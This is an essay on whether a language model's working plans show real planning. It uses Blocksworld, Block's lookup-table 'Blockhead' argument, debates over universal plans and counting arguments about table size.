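# Does a working plan show planning? Lookup tables, Blockhead and language models

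## What is in question when a text predictor writes a plan that works?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each item, or token, in a fixed vocabulary as the one that comes next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Some tokens are whole words and some are fragments. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Whether the text is a recipe, a legal brief or a plan for a bank robbery, it is produced one token at a time, and "text predictor" is a fair name for any system that works this way.

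A neural network does the calculating. Text enters it as lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate values it produces for a particular text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over trillions of words to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Companies then train the network further on sample answers and human rankings of its output to make it a chatbot.

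Much of the text used to train language models is about people who want something and try to get it. To continue a heist story well, a model has to write the next steps of the heist. In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the writer Janus generalized from this in an essay called *Simulators*. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue a goal unprompted, genies that carry out an order and then wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. On this view, the trained network resembles a law of physics for text, and the characters resemble things that move under that law. The network can write the thief's next move and then the detective's without sharing either character's goal, and the thief's goal disappears when the scene changes.

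The picture explains how a system with no fixed goal of its own can write the words of someone who has one, but not why the plans in those words should be any good. A novelist can make a plan succeed by writing that the safe opened on the third try. A reader who carries out the plan in the real world needs it to fit the facts. If it does, something has to account for that fit.

### A problem with three blocks

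Blocksworld, a standard problem in research on automated planning, is small enough to show this in full. Labelled blocks stand on a table, some on top of others. A move takes a block with nothing on it and puts it on the table, which always has room, or on another block with nothing on it. A problem consists of a starting arrangement and a goal, and a solution is a list of legal moves from the start to the goal.

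Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Arrangement | Move |
|---|---|
| C on A; B alone | Put C on the table |
| A, B and C all on the table | Put B on C |
| B on C; A alone | Put A on B |
| A on B on C | None: this is the goal |

The problem takes at least three moves, because every block has to end up on something different from what it started on. Putting B on C first achieves half of the goal, but C is still standing on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The solver then has to take the pile apart again and needs five moves in all.

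Now suppose that someone describes the problem to a language model in plain English and the model replies with the three moves in the right order. Anyone with three wooden blocks can confirm that the reply is correct. From many successes of this sort, people draw a conclusion about the system that produced them:

1. The text contains plans.
2. The plans work, and they work in new situations.
3. Only planning produces plans that work in new situations.
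4. So something in the system plans.

Reading the text and moving the blocks will establish the first two statements, provided that "new" has a clear meaning. The argument depends mainly on the claim that only planning could have produced the plan. The conclusion deliberately leaves open what did the planning. "Something in the system" might be the network as it computes a single token, the whole loop of network and growing text, or, if the simulator picture is right, a character who exists only while the text about that character continues.

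It is also hasty to conclude that a network only predicts tokens, and so cannot plan, because it was trained to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out the training that follows the prediction stage. A training objective rewards correct predictions of the solver's next move but leaves open how the network arrives at them.

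### Plans, planning and policies

A plan is a sequence of actions offered as a way to get from a starting situation to a goal. The evacuation notice on the back of a hotel door is a plan, and a good one, although the door has never planned anything. Planning is a process, and *planning* in the sense at issue here requires three things of it:

- it represents what actions would lead to;
- it compares those outcomes with a goal;
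- it selects an action because of that comparison.

The three legal opening moves in the example are C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. A planner represents the arrangement that B onto C would produce, registers that A would then be at the bottom of the pile, and so makes a different move. If the process generates and evaluates several sequences of moves, it is a search. But not all planning is search. Someone who reasons backwards that C must form the base of the tower, and so must come down first, is planning even though they consider only one sequence.

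Other definitions of planning exist, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes "planning behavior" as a broad term with many facets. The three requirements resemble what *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how speakers choose their words, describes as forward simulation, in which an agent generates possible futures that would follow from an action and uses their value to guide its choice. The study also considers the possibility that the speaker has already settled the later words and that these constrain the present one. Its findings fit both accounts. Even in people, then, a close match between an early choice and what comes later is weak evidence about the process that produced the match.

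The word "represents" also needs care, since almost any state inside a network correlates with something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who uses it only to soak up spilled milk is not using that information.

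Requiring a causal role rules out many things that might otherwise pass for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An investigator could probably read many of the coming numbers off its activations, yet counting in twos takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates "planning-compatible" representations, which an investigator can detect, from causally active planning sites, where changing the activations changes what the model later writes. Both papers study a modest goal, a particular word later in the text. Planning a tower of blocks requires more, because the system also has to get right what each move does to the blocks.

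Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as the rule by which an agent selects actions, a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A language model fits this definition exactly, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Calling it a policy doesn't rule out planning, because the term doesn't specify how actions are chosen. A policy may run a long search before every action, or it may be a lookup table, which has a separate entry for every input, so that answers are looked up and not worked out. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* lists such tables as one kind of policy, with entries of the form "if the chess board is in this state, I take this move", and puts neural networks under other headings.

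Three blocks allow only thirteen arrangements, so the table for building the tower of A on B on C would fit on a postcard. Each line gives one arrangement and the best next move, and anyone who follows the table will build the tower from any start in the fewest possible moves. The line for the problem above reads "C on A, B alone: put C on the table". It contains no forecast of what the move leads to and no comparison with the goal. The person following the table need not plan, though whoever wrote it may have. So for three blocks and a fixed goal, someone can produce a working plan without planning. Other methods fall between the table and a full search, such as a network trained to give immediately the answers a search would have found, or a rule of thumb that usually works.

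If a language model plans, it could do so in its activations, before the first word of the answer appears, or in the text it writes. When the model replies with only the three moves, any planning would have to happen in the activations. They need not hold all three moves from the start, because the network runs again for each token and could work out each move as it comes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the alternative to planning "improvisation" and gives criteria for telling the two apart inside a network.

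Many recent models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. A model might write that moving B onto C would leave A stuck, then settle on moving C to the table. The passage states the outcomes and the goal, and since the loop feeds every written token back into the network, the written comparison could well be what produces the choice. But Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey cites evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that training on invalid or even nonsensical steps sometimes improves performance. The written reasoning may produce the answer, or it may only resemble what people write before they answer.

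### What counts as a new situation

The postcard fails when someone adds a fourth block. Whether a working plan shows planning therefore depends on how new the situation is, and "new" can mean at least three different things.

A problem may be new only in its wording. For example, the blocks may be called crates, or be labelled with colours instead of letters, while their arrangement stays the same. Solving such a problem rules out little more than a lookup table that needs an exact match to its input.

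A new problem may follow the same rules as known ones and differ only in using an arrangement that nobody has written down before. Such problems are easy to produce. Four blocks allow 73 starting arrangements and ten allow nearly 59 million, and each can be paired with many different goals. A system that solves new ten-block problems has something more general than a list of problems it has seen, but this could still be a fixed routine for stacking blocks. One such routine puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. It always works, though it often wastes moves, and it never has to compare possible futures.

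The problem may also be of a new kind. For example, a block may now rest only on a heavier one, or every move must shift two blocks together. The routine for ordinary Blocksworld may then produce illegal moves, and the system has to work out consequences from rules it has just read. Success at this level is stronger evidence of planning than success at the others, but it is hard to tell whether a kind of problem is new to the system, because one that is new to the examiner may appear in the training data.

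Statisticians make a related distinction between interpolation, which means answering in regions that the training examples cover well, and extrapolation, which means answering beyond them. Sceptics often say that language models can only interpolate. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replied that the distinction is hard to make outside toy cases, because inputs vary in so many ways at once that nearly every new one lies outside the examples by some measure. Another comment in the same discussion quoted a paper on AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Several earlier solutions had been announced as novel before people found that the literature already contained answers. This shows how easily experts can be wrong about what is new, though not that the models copied those answers.

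### The dispute over the *Nature* comment

In February 2026, philosophers were arguing over an inference of this form, about intelligence instead of planning. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they assess evidence in three tiers: ordinary conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, then revolutionary discoveries. They hold that leading models already meet the first two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that people credit one another with intelligence because of behaviour, without looking inside anybody's head, and that "the same applies to artificial systems".

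The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments below that report. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could in principle handle any task that goes through a keyboard, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had described a conversing machine of this type in 1981. Maudlin accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but he thinks they do so by looking for the best explanation, using everything they know, including the fact that a human without a phone produced the behaviour. Similarly, a shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but no longer can once she learns that somebody has been stocking the shop with convincing fakes.

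The same point applies to the blocks. When a child avoids the trap with B and C, onlookers know roughly how people do this from doing it themselves, and that knowledge supports the conclusion that the child thought ahead. When a language model produces the same three moves, they know much less about how it did so. A defender of the inference could claim that planning is the best explanation of such plans, instead of claiming that only planning produces them. This is more plausible, but it requires comparing planning with each rival explanation.

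Another commenter asked Maudlin whether output alone could ever be good enough to settle the matter, and he said no. He agreed that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but said this was irrelevant because the example was meant to make a conceptual point. He also wrote that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output need not be so large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which he needs to show. The table example shows only that good output does not guarantee intelligence, which leaves open whether a particular network is intelligent.

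Replying in the same thread, Cameron Buckner brought up AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When its makers disabled the search that lets it look ahead and had it choose moves from its trained policy network alone, it still played at the level of a skilled human. Buckner also pointed to experiments on the activations of language models, which he thinks justify the claim that some models carry out something like an algorithm. The AlphaGo result counts against inferring look-ahead from good moves, and the experiments count against assuming that nothing like it happens inside a language model. Both findings relied on information about the systems' internals rather than output alone.

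## What does Block's lookup-table machine show?

The lookup table in Maudlin's objection comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which defends psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

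Block was arguing against behaviourists, who explain mental terms by what a creature does or would do. To refute them, he needed a case with all the right behaviour and none of the intelligence. He first gave the behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he could find, then described such a case.

### A definition without a judge

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) had proposed a game, now called the Turing Test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. If intelligence were the same thing as passing this test, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had failed for some irrelevant reason or passed by luck. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass removes that problem but still relies on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical or accept a program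 that has no intelligence. Block's example of the latter mistake is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which looked for key words and returned stock replies. Anyone who mentioned their father might be asked what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore dropped the judge. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could say what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on the notion of intelligence, though he doubted it. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, which a system can have without using it. On the resulting view, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be able to handle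 anything the interrogator might have typed as well as what she did type.

Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism, and Block thought them decisive against behaviourist accounts of pain, belief and desire:

- **Other mental states get in the way.** Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one on offer only if they believe that it is an ice cream and not, say, axle grease. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach concluded that no desire comes with a fixed set of behaviours.
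- **People can act.** Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and Block adds the reverse case of people who show it perfectly but never feel it.
- **Some people cannot act at all.** A paralysed person can be in pain without doing any of the usual things.

None of these objections defeats the new definition. A paralysed person still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and so does a clever person who pretends to be stupid. The remaining case is a perfect actor who pretends to be intelligent but isn't. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain this way, but hard to see how an actor could fake intelligence on every topic without being intelligent. So the older objections don't rule out that a capacity for sensible conversation is enough for intelligence.

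### Aunt Bertha on tape

Block's machine is an unintelligent system that keeps up the pretence. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A string of sentences is *typable* if a human typist could type all of it in that time. The number of typable strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words that anyone can type. Block calls a typable string a *sensible string* if it reads as a conversation in which one party, say the author of every second sentence, always replies sensibly. The standard is generous enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the conversation opens with a request for it.

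A large team of programmers, with a long time and a very large grant, lists all the sensible strings. To make the replies convincing they imitate one definite person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions. The machine then uses the list as follows:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
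3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

This goes on until the hour is up. In another version, the programmers store a tree. Under every possible opening they put one sensible reply, under that reply a branch for everything the interrogator could type next, and so on. Strings with the same beginning share one stored copy of it, which saves a great deal of tape. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the programmers would have to store pauses too. Aunt Bertha would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal that the interrogator was talking to a machine.

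The machine, which later writers nicknamed Blockhead, has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent under the neo-Turing Test conception. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It matches characters and prints what comes next, and any wit or good sense in its replies came from the programmers. He concludes that the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

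A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but it isn't a counterexample as Block's machine is, because a person at the other end hears the question. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine. Its programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so the capacity to respond belongs to the machine, even though the intelligence on display does not.

The example does not depend on typing either. Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because of their eyes. But only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all, with a suitable movement for each, and run a robot from that table.

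### The programmers, the grandmasters and the clock

Block credits the table machine's intelligence to the people who wrote its replies, but he does not assume that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If engineers build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own however much their parents did to produce it. When the table machine makes a pun, though, someone on the team had already thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation, so the cleverness is theirs. In Blocksworld, a program that searches through possible moves can find a solution its author has never seen, while a table can only return solutions already stored in it.

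Another objection is that people judge intelligence by performance, and Block has merely redefined the word to include what goes on inside. He answers with a chess story that he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone watching would think Jones a genius until they learned the method, which he had read about in a comic book. They would then change their minds about his performance without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows for impressive performances that mislead.

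The third objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. If the tester stopped at a random moment, the test might outlast the machine's stored strings. Block replies that people have limits too. Nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted five hundred years, and a definition of intelligence that humans fail is of little use to the behaviourist. The objector may answer that people could go on for ever if death, boredom and limited memory did not interfere, whereas the machine would still reach the end of its strings. Block accepts that this is probably true, but to state it, the objector has to distinguish the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, which means talking about internal processing, in line with psychologism. Setting aside only death would not help the objector, because people who cannot erase old memories might eventually run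 out of room for new ones.

The objection identifies a real difference. A general routine for stacking blocks works for any number of them, while a table works only up to its longest entry. But an examiner cannot observe this difference directly, because she can set only finitely many problems of finite length, and for any such set, some possible table gets every problem right.

### How little the thesis rules out

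Block uses the Martians to show that psychologism is not a prejudice against minds that work differently from human ones. In his example, people trade with Martians, publish in their journals and enjoy their films, and then psychologists discover that Martians process information quite differently. Perhaps one species reasons directly with sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians are unintelligent. His thesis rules out at least one kind of processing as a source of intelligent behaviour but allows that many very different kinds may qualify.

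Block does not say what a machine would need to be intelligent. He writes that the table machine lacks a certain "richness", which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. His argument doesn't require a full definition, just as anybody could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one. He is also unsure what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. He compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?", but accepts that he might then have to call the machine intelligent.

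Anyone who wants to use Block's argument against an actual system, such as a language model, therefore has to show that the system's processing is relevantly like reading answers off a table, or is deficient in some other way that they can describe. Showing that a language model differs from a brain isn't enough, since the Martians differ from humans as well.

### A table of plans

Block's machine is easy to adapt to planning. Each key in the table is a typed description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, up to some fixed length. The entry beside it is a plan that would work, or a statement that none exists. For follow-up messages, the table uses Block's tree, and the key is the whole exchange so far. If someone describes the three-block problem, with C on A and B alone, the machine prints the three moves, starting with C to the table. If the user then adds that only two moves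 are allowed, the machine matches the longer string and prints a different entry, a statement that the goal can't be reached.

Block considers the worry that old recordings would fail on current events. Stored plans raise the same worry, since a stored route to the airport may no longer work if a bridge closed this morning. But a human planner who hadn't heard about the closure would make the same mistake, and if the user mentions it, the table has a separate entry for that longer message.

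Like the postcard table for three blocks, this machine does not plan when it answers, however many situations it covers. The entry might include a sentence explaining that putting B onto C would leave A stuck at the bottom. The machine would then print that explanation with the move, but it would not have used the explanation to select the move.

This version assumes less than Block's original. His argument depends on the judgement that the table is unintelligent. McDermott says almost everyone who hears of the table shares that judgement, but he argues that they reach it too quickly. Planning is defined here as a kind of process, so examining the table's process is enough to tell whether it plans. A behaviourist could insist that "planning" just means reliably producing plans that work. The table would then plan by definition, and so would any language model whose plans were good enough,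 but this would not explain how either of them arrives at its moves.

A lookup table could also, in principle, match the output of any particular language model. A model reads at most a fixed number of tokens at a time, from a fixed vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many texts. The table would list every one of these texts with the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. If software drew tokens from the table as it does from the model's output, it would produce the same texts equally often. Even if the model plans in its activations before it writes a word, nobody could tell it from the table by reading their outputs.

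The first section argued that working plans show planning because only planning produces plans that work in new situations. The table is a counterexample to that premise if "new" means new to the examiner, because a complete table will contain a solution even if she invents a problem that nobody has posed before.

A defender could reply that the premise concerns problems that are new to the system, and that no problem is new to the table because it has an entry for every one. This saves the premise, but the argument also assumes that the plans work in new situations, and an examiner can no longer establish that by reading the text and moving the blocks. She would have to know what the system has stored. So on either meaning of "new", the text alone is not enough to establish the conclusion.

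### Is the fault in what the machine says?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. He holds that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour and that its internal processes are irrelevant, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that another person whispers to him. Like Wittgenstein, he maintains that there may be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

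The sentences themselves cannot be the problem, since Block stipulated that they are all sensible. The suitor is different because he is reciting words whispered to him. An onlooker could discover this by noticing the whisperer, without knowing anything about the suitor's brain. So Ben-Yami's comparison does suggest an alternative to psychologism, on which the source of the words matters rather than the inner mechanism.

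The comparison is imperfect, though. The person whispering to the suitor can hear what his beloved says, so the suitor is more like the two-way radio than the table. Block also holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come about by cosmic accident, and then it would not be reciting anyone's words.

A behaviourist might try to find the machine's fault by examining a longer stretch of its behaviour. McDermott points out that the judges must not compare transcripts, because one table governs all their conversations. The tree version always gives the same reply to the same opening, which might make judges suspicious if they did compare. But the programmers could treat all the conversations as a single long one and vary the replies from judge to judge, which would make the table bigger but no more intelligent.

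Even if Ben-Yami is right about intelligence, his view does not support inferring planning from a working plan. A reader who has only the poem cannot tell whether the suitor composed it or somebody whispered it to him. Planning is an internal process, so a system that plans cannot have mere chaos inside, whatever may be true of intelligence.

### What Turing needed to claim

The idea of the lookup table is older than Block's paper. In their chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot trace it to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that looks up every response in a "dictionary". Shannon and McCarthy wanted a definition of thinking that would distinguish someone who works out an answer from someone who has memorised it. Their problem is very close to the question of whether a working plan shows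 planning.

Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Block's table would refute Turing only if he had defined thinking as success in his game. A definition must hold in every possible world. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, for example, no possible world contains a married bachelor. One imaginary world with an unthinking winner would therefore refute a definition of thinking as success in the game. But Turing said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to give a definition. In his 1950 paper he also allowed that a machine might think so differently from a human that it lost the game, which such a definition would rule out. In their view, he needed to claim only that in the actual world, where nobody could build the table or search it in time, any machine that does well in the game thinks.

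This is partly a dispute about how to read Turing, whom Block elsewhere credits with an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. The neo-Turing Test conception remains refuted despite this dispute, because Block presents it as a claim about the concept of intelligence. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining thinking, but admits he cannot see what difference possible worlds make.

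Whether the machine could be built matters to the inference about planning. The table refutes the claim that only planning produces plans that work in new situations if that claim covers every conceivable system. It is not a counterexample if the claim covers only systems that exist or could be built, because nobody could build it. Even this narrower claim has to be about a wide range of problems, since anyone can write out the postcard-sized table for three blocks.

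The narrower claim is easier to believe, but Copeland and Proudfoot's defence of Turing is not enough to support it. Their defence rules out the giant table as an alternative to planning, but not other methods, such as a rule of thumb that usually works or a network like AlphaGo's, which played well with its search switched off. Defending the claim would require showing that no such method can produce the plans in question.

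### Evidence that falls short of proof

McDermott also complains that many people have drawn too much from Block's example. They conclude that programmers always have some trick for faking intelligence, and therefore that passing the Turing Test is no evidence of intelligence. The corresponding mistake about planning is to conclude that working plans are no evidence of planning. The table shows only that a system can produce working plans without planning.

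One thing entails another when the first is impossible without the second, so a single imaginary exception disproves an entailment. Philosophers usually use Blockhead as such an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* presents it as a putative knockdown objection to behavioural conditions that are supposed to be logically sufficient for having a mind. But something can be evidence for a conclusion without entailing it. A wet street is evidence of rain even though a burst pipe could have made it wet.

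The chess story doesn't support the stronger conclusion. Block says that Jones's performance is no evidence of his intelligence, but he says this of a performance whose method is known. Before anyone knew about the copying, good results against two grandmasters were excellent evidence that Jones could play. Learning the method cancels that evidence without showing that he plays badly. Similarly, we can stop treating the quality of a system's plans as a sign of planning once we find that it merely reads them off a table, but we don't have that reason when we know nothing about how the system works.

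The philosopher James Moor proposed reading Turing's test in this spirit, as a way of collecting evidence that later results could overturn. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, objects that Turing also had a view about what intelligence is. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", one whose application depends partly on the observer's state of mind. Whatever the merits of that view of intelligence, Moor's approach suits planning as defined here well, because planning either takes place in a system or doesn't, regardless of how observers respond.

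How strong the evidence is depends on a comparison. Let H be the hypothesis that a system plans, and let E be the observation that it solved fifty unfamiliar problems. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left-hand side is the odds that the system plans, given its solutions. These equal the odds before seeing the solutions, multiplied by the ratio of the share of planners that would do this well to the share of non-planners that would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds start out even and that eight in ten planners and two in ten non-planners would solve the fifty problems. The ratio is then 4, and the probability that the system plans rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If non-planners would succeed as often as planners, the ratio is 1 and the fifty solutions don't change the odds.

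Block's table shows that a non-planner could conceivably solve all fifty. The ratio depends on how often the non-planners an examiner might actually meet would do so, which the table doesn't show.

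## Could such a table exist, and does it matter if it could not?

Nobody could build Block's machine. Block took up this objection in 1981 and calculated the number of possible strings. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, as an admittedly arbitrary guess, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

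McDermott counted more carefully, using the tree version of the machine. His judge may type up to 500 characters at a turn, choosing from 94 visible characters and the space. This gives 95^500, or about 7.3 × 10^988, possible opening messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so McDermott restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with some room for invented names and a little punctuation. About 3.3 × 10^367 messages remain. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is about 10^-35 metres, and physicists doubt that anything smaller could store information. The branches for a single message would not fit into the observable universe, even at one branch per cubic Planck length.

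The tree branches in the same way after every reply, so with fifty exchanges in the hour, McDermott estimates about 10^17,500 nodes. (Multiplying out his figures gives nearer 10^18,350, but the tree is too large to fit either way.) He also assumes that each message arrives all at once. Otherwise, a judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" slowly, then quickly, and ask which was which, and the tree would need a branch for every possible rhythm of typing.

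The two totals differ so much because Block counts only meaningful sentences of one length, while McDermott's tree has to cover almost anything the judge might type. But both grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each extra turn multiplies the size of the table by the number of things someone could say in that turn.

### Counting arrangements of blocks

A table of plans can be much smaller than a table of conversations. In Blocksworld, the number of ways to arrange n labelled blocks is

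A(n) = Σ (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), summed over k from 1 to n.

Here k is the number of stacks. The n blocks can be lined up in n! orders, and cutting the line at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps makes k stacks. There are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose the gaps. The order of the stacks on the table doesn't matter, so the formula divides by k!. Three blocks can form one stack in 6 ways, two stacks in 6 ways and three stacks in 1 way, for a total of 13.

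| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | about 3.5 × 10^15 |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10^20 | about 10^41 |
| 50 | about 4 × 10^68 | about 10^137 |

For ten blocks and one fixed goal, a table of best next moves has 59 million entries and would take up less space on a phone than a film does. Covering every goal takes about 3.5 million billion entries, which a large data centre could hold. For twenty blocks and every goal, the table would be too big to build. Stored at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it would take up about 900 times the volume of the Earth.

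So an examiner who sets ten-block problems cannot dismiss the table as too large. She can if she sets twenty-block problems with varying goals, and each problem will still fit into a few lines of text. These figures also assume that the system receives the arrangement in some standard form. A table whose keys are typed descriptions would need a separate entry for every wording of the same problem. A program could avoid this by first translating the description into a standard form, but then it would be doing more than looking things up.

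### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether to use tables of this kind in practice. Marcel Schoppers had proposed what he called universal plans in 1987. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions. A classical planner works out a sequence of moves from the start to the goal. An agent with a universal plan examines the current state after each step and takes the action the plan assigns to it. If someone knocks over the tower, the agent carries on from the new arrangement. The postcard table for three blocks is a universal plan, and so is any other policy that covers every state.

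Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, called the approach "an (almost) universally bad idea". He was willing to ignore the computation needed to build the table in advance, but he objected that its size must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an agent facing interesting problems has to do some inference when it is time to act.

His case rested on a counting argument, given here in general form. Suppose n yes-or-no facts describe a situation and the agent has four possible actions. There are 2^n situations, and a plan can assign any of the four actions to each, so there are 4^(2^n) universal plans. Descriptions b bits long can distinguish at most 2^b plans. Nearly all universal plans therefore need descriptions of about 2 × 2^n bits, whatever the encoding. For forty facts that is about two trillion bits, and each additional fact doubles that number.

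This argument is weak because it covers only "nearly all" plans, and most of the plans it counts assign actions to situations without any pattern, so nobody wants to use them. Schoppers's defence relied largely on the observation that real planning problems have structure, and Blocksworld certainly does. The routine of unstacking the blocks and rebuilding from the bottom becomes a universal plan if it takes apart only the stacks that have something out of place. A table of this rule for twenty blocks and a single goal would have more than 10^20 lines, but a program for it needs only a few.

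Ginsberg thought that Schoppers hoped for a complete universal plan, but that others in the field, including Philip Agre and David Chapman, expected an agent to have only an approximation. He extended his criticism to Pengi, Agre and Chapman's program for playing a video game. Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the criticism did not apply to Pengi. He described a similar program that efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", a task Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans. Chapman named his program Blockhead, but it is not a version of Block's machine. AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 4* (1989) printed the whole exchange, including a reply from Schoppers that defended universal plans "as caches", meaning stores of ready answers.

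Ginsberg was right about literal tables, but the inference he wanted an agent to do when it acts need not be planning. Applying the stacking rule, for example, takes some computation to check which blocks are out of place, but no planning.

### What fifty unpredictable questions reveal

The size of a full table would not matter if a small one could pass the test. An examiner can ask only a limited number of questions, and a table with answers to just those questions would be tiny. To rule out a table because of its size, she has to infer from the few answers she sees that the system could have answered a great many other questions.

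Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, borrows a method from theoretical computer science called an interactive proof, in which a verifier puts unpredictable questions to a prover and accepts the prover's claim with a small risk of error that she can calculate. In one of his examples, the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which network the copy came from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy contains no clue and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2^k, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

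Now suppose that a table has good answers to a fraction f of the possible questions, and that the examiner draws k questions at random, each independently of the others. The chance that the table answers all of them is f^k. With fifty questions:

| Fraction covered (f) | Chance of passing all fifty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 1 in 10^15 |
| 0.9 | about 0.5% |
| 0.99 | about 61% |

Fifty correct answers therefore make it almost certain that a system can answer more than half of what she might have asked, though they don't show that it can answer everything. Shieber's version allows some odd replies, because people give them too. He credits a system with a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and he requires sensible responses to three quarters of the sample. The chance that a system without the capacity would respond sensibly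 in three quarters of k tests is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

A table that covers half the questions is not much easier to build than a complete one, since half of 10^17,500 is still absurdly large. The examiner can therefore learn from a sample of questions how large any table behind the answers would have to be.

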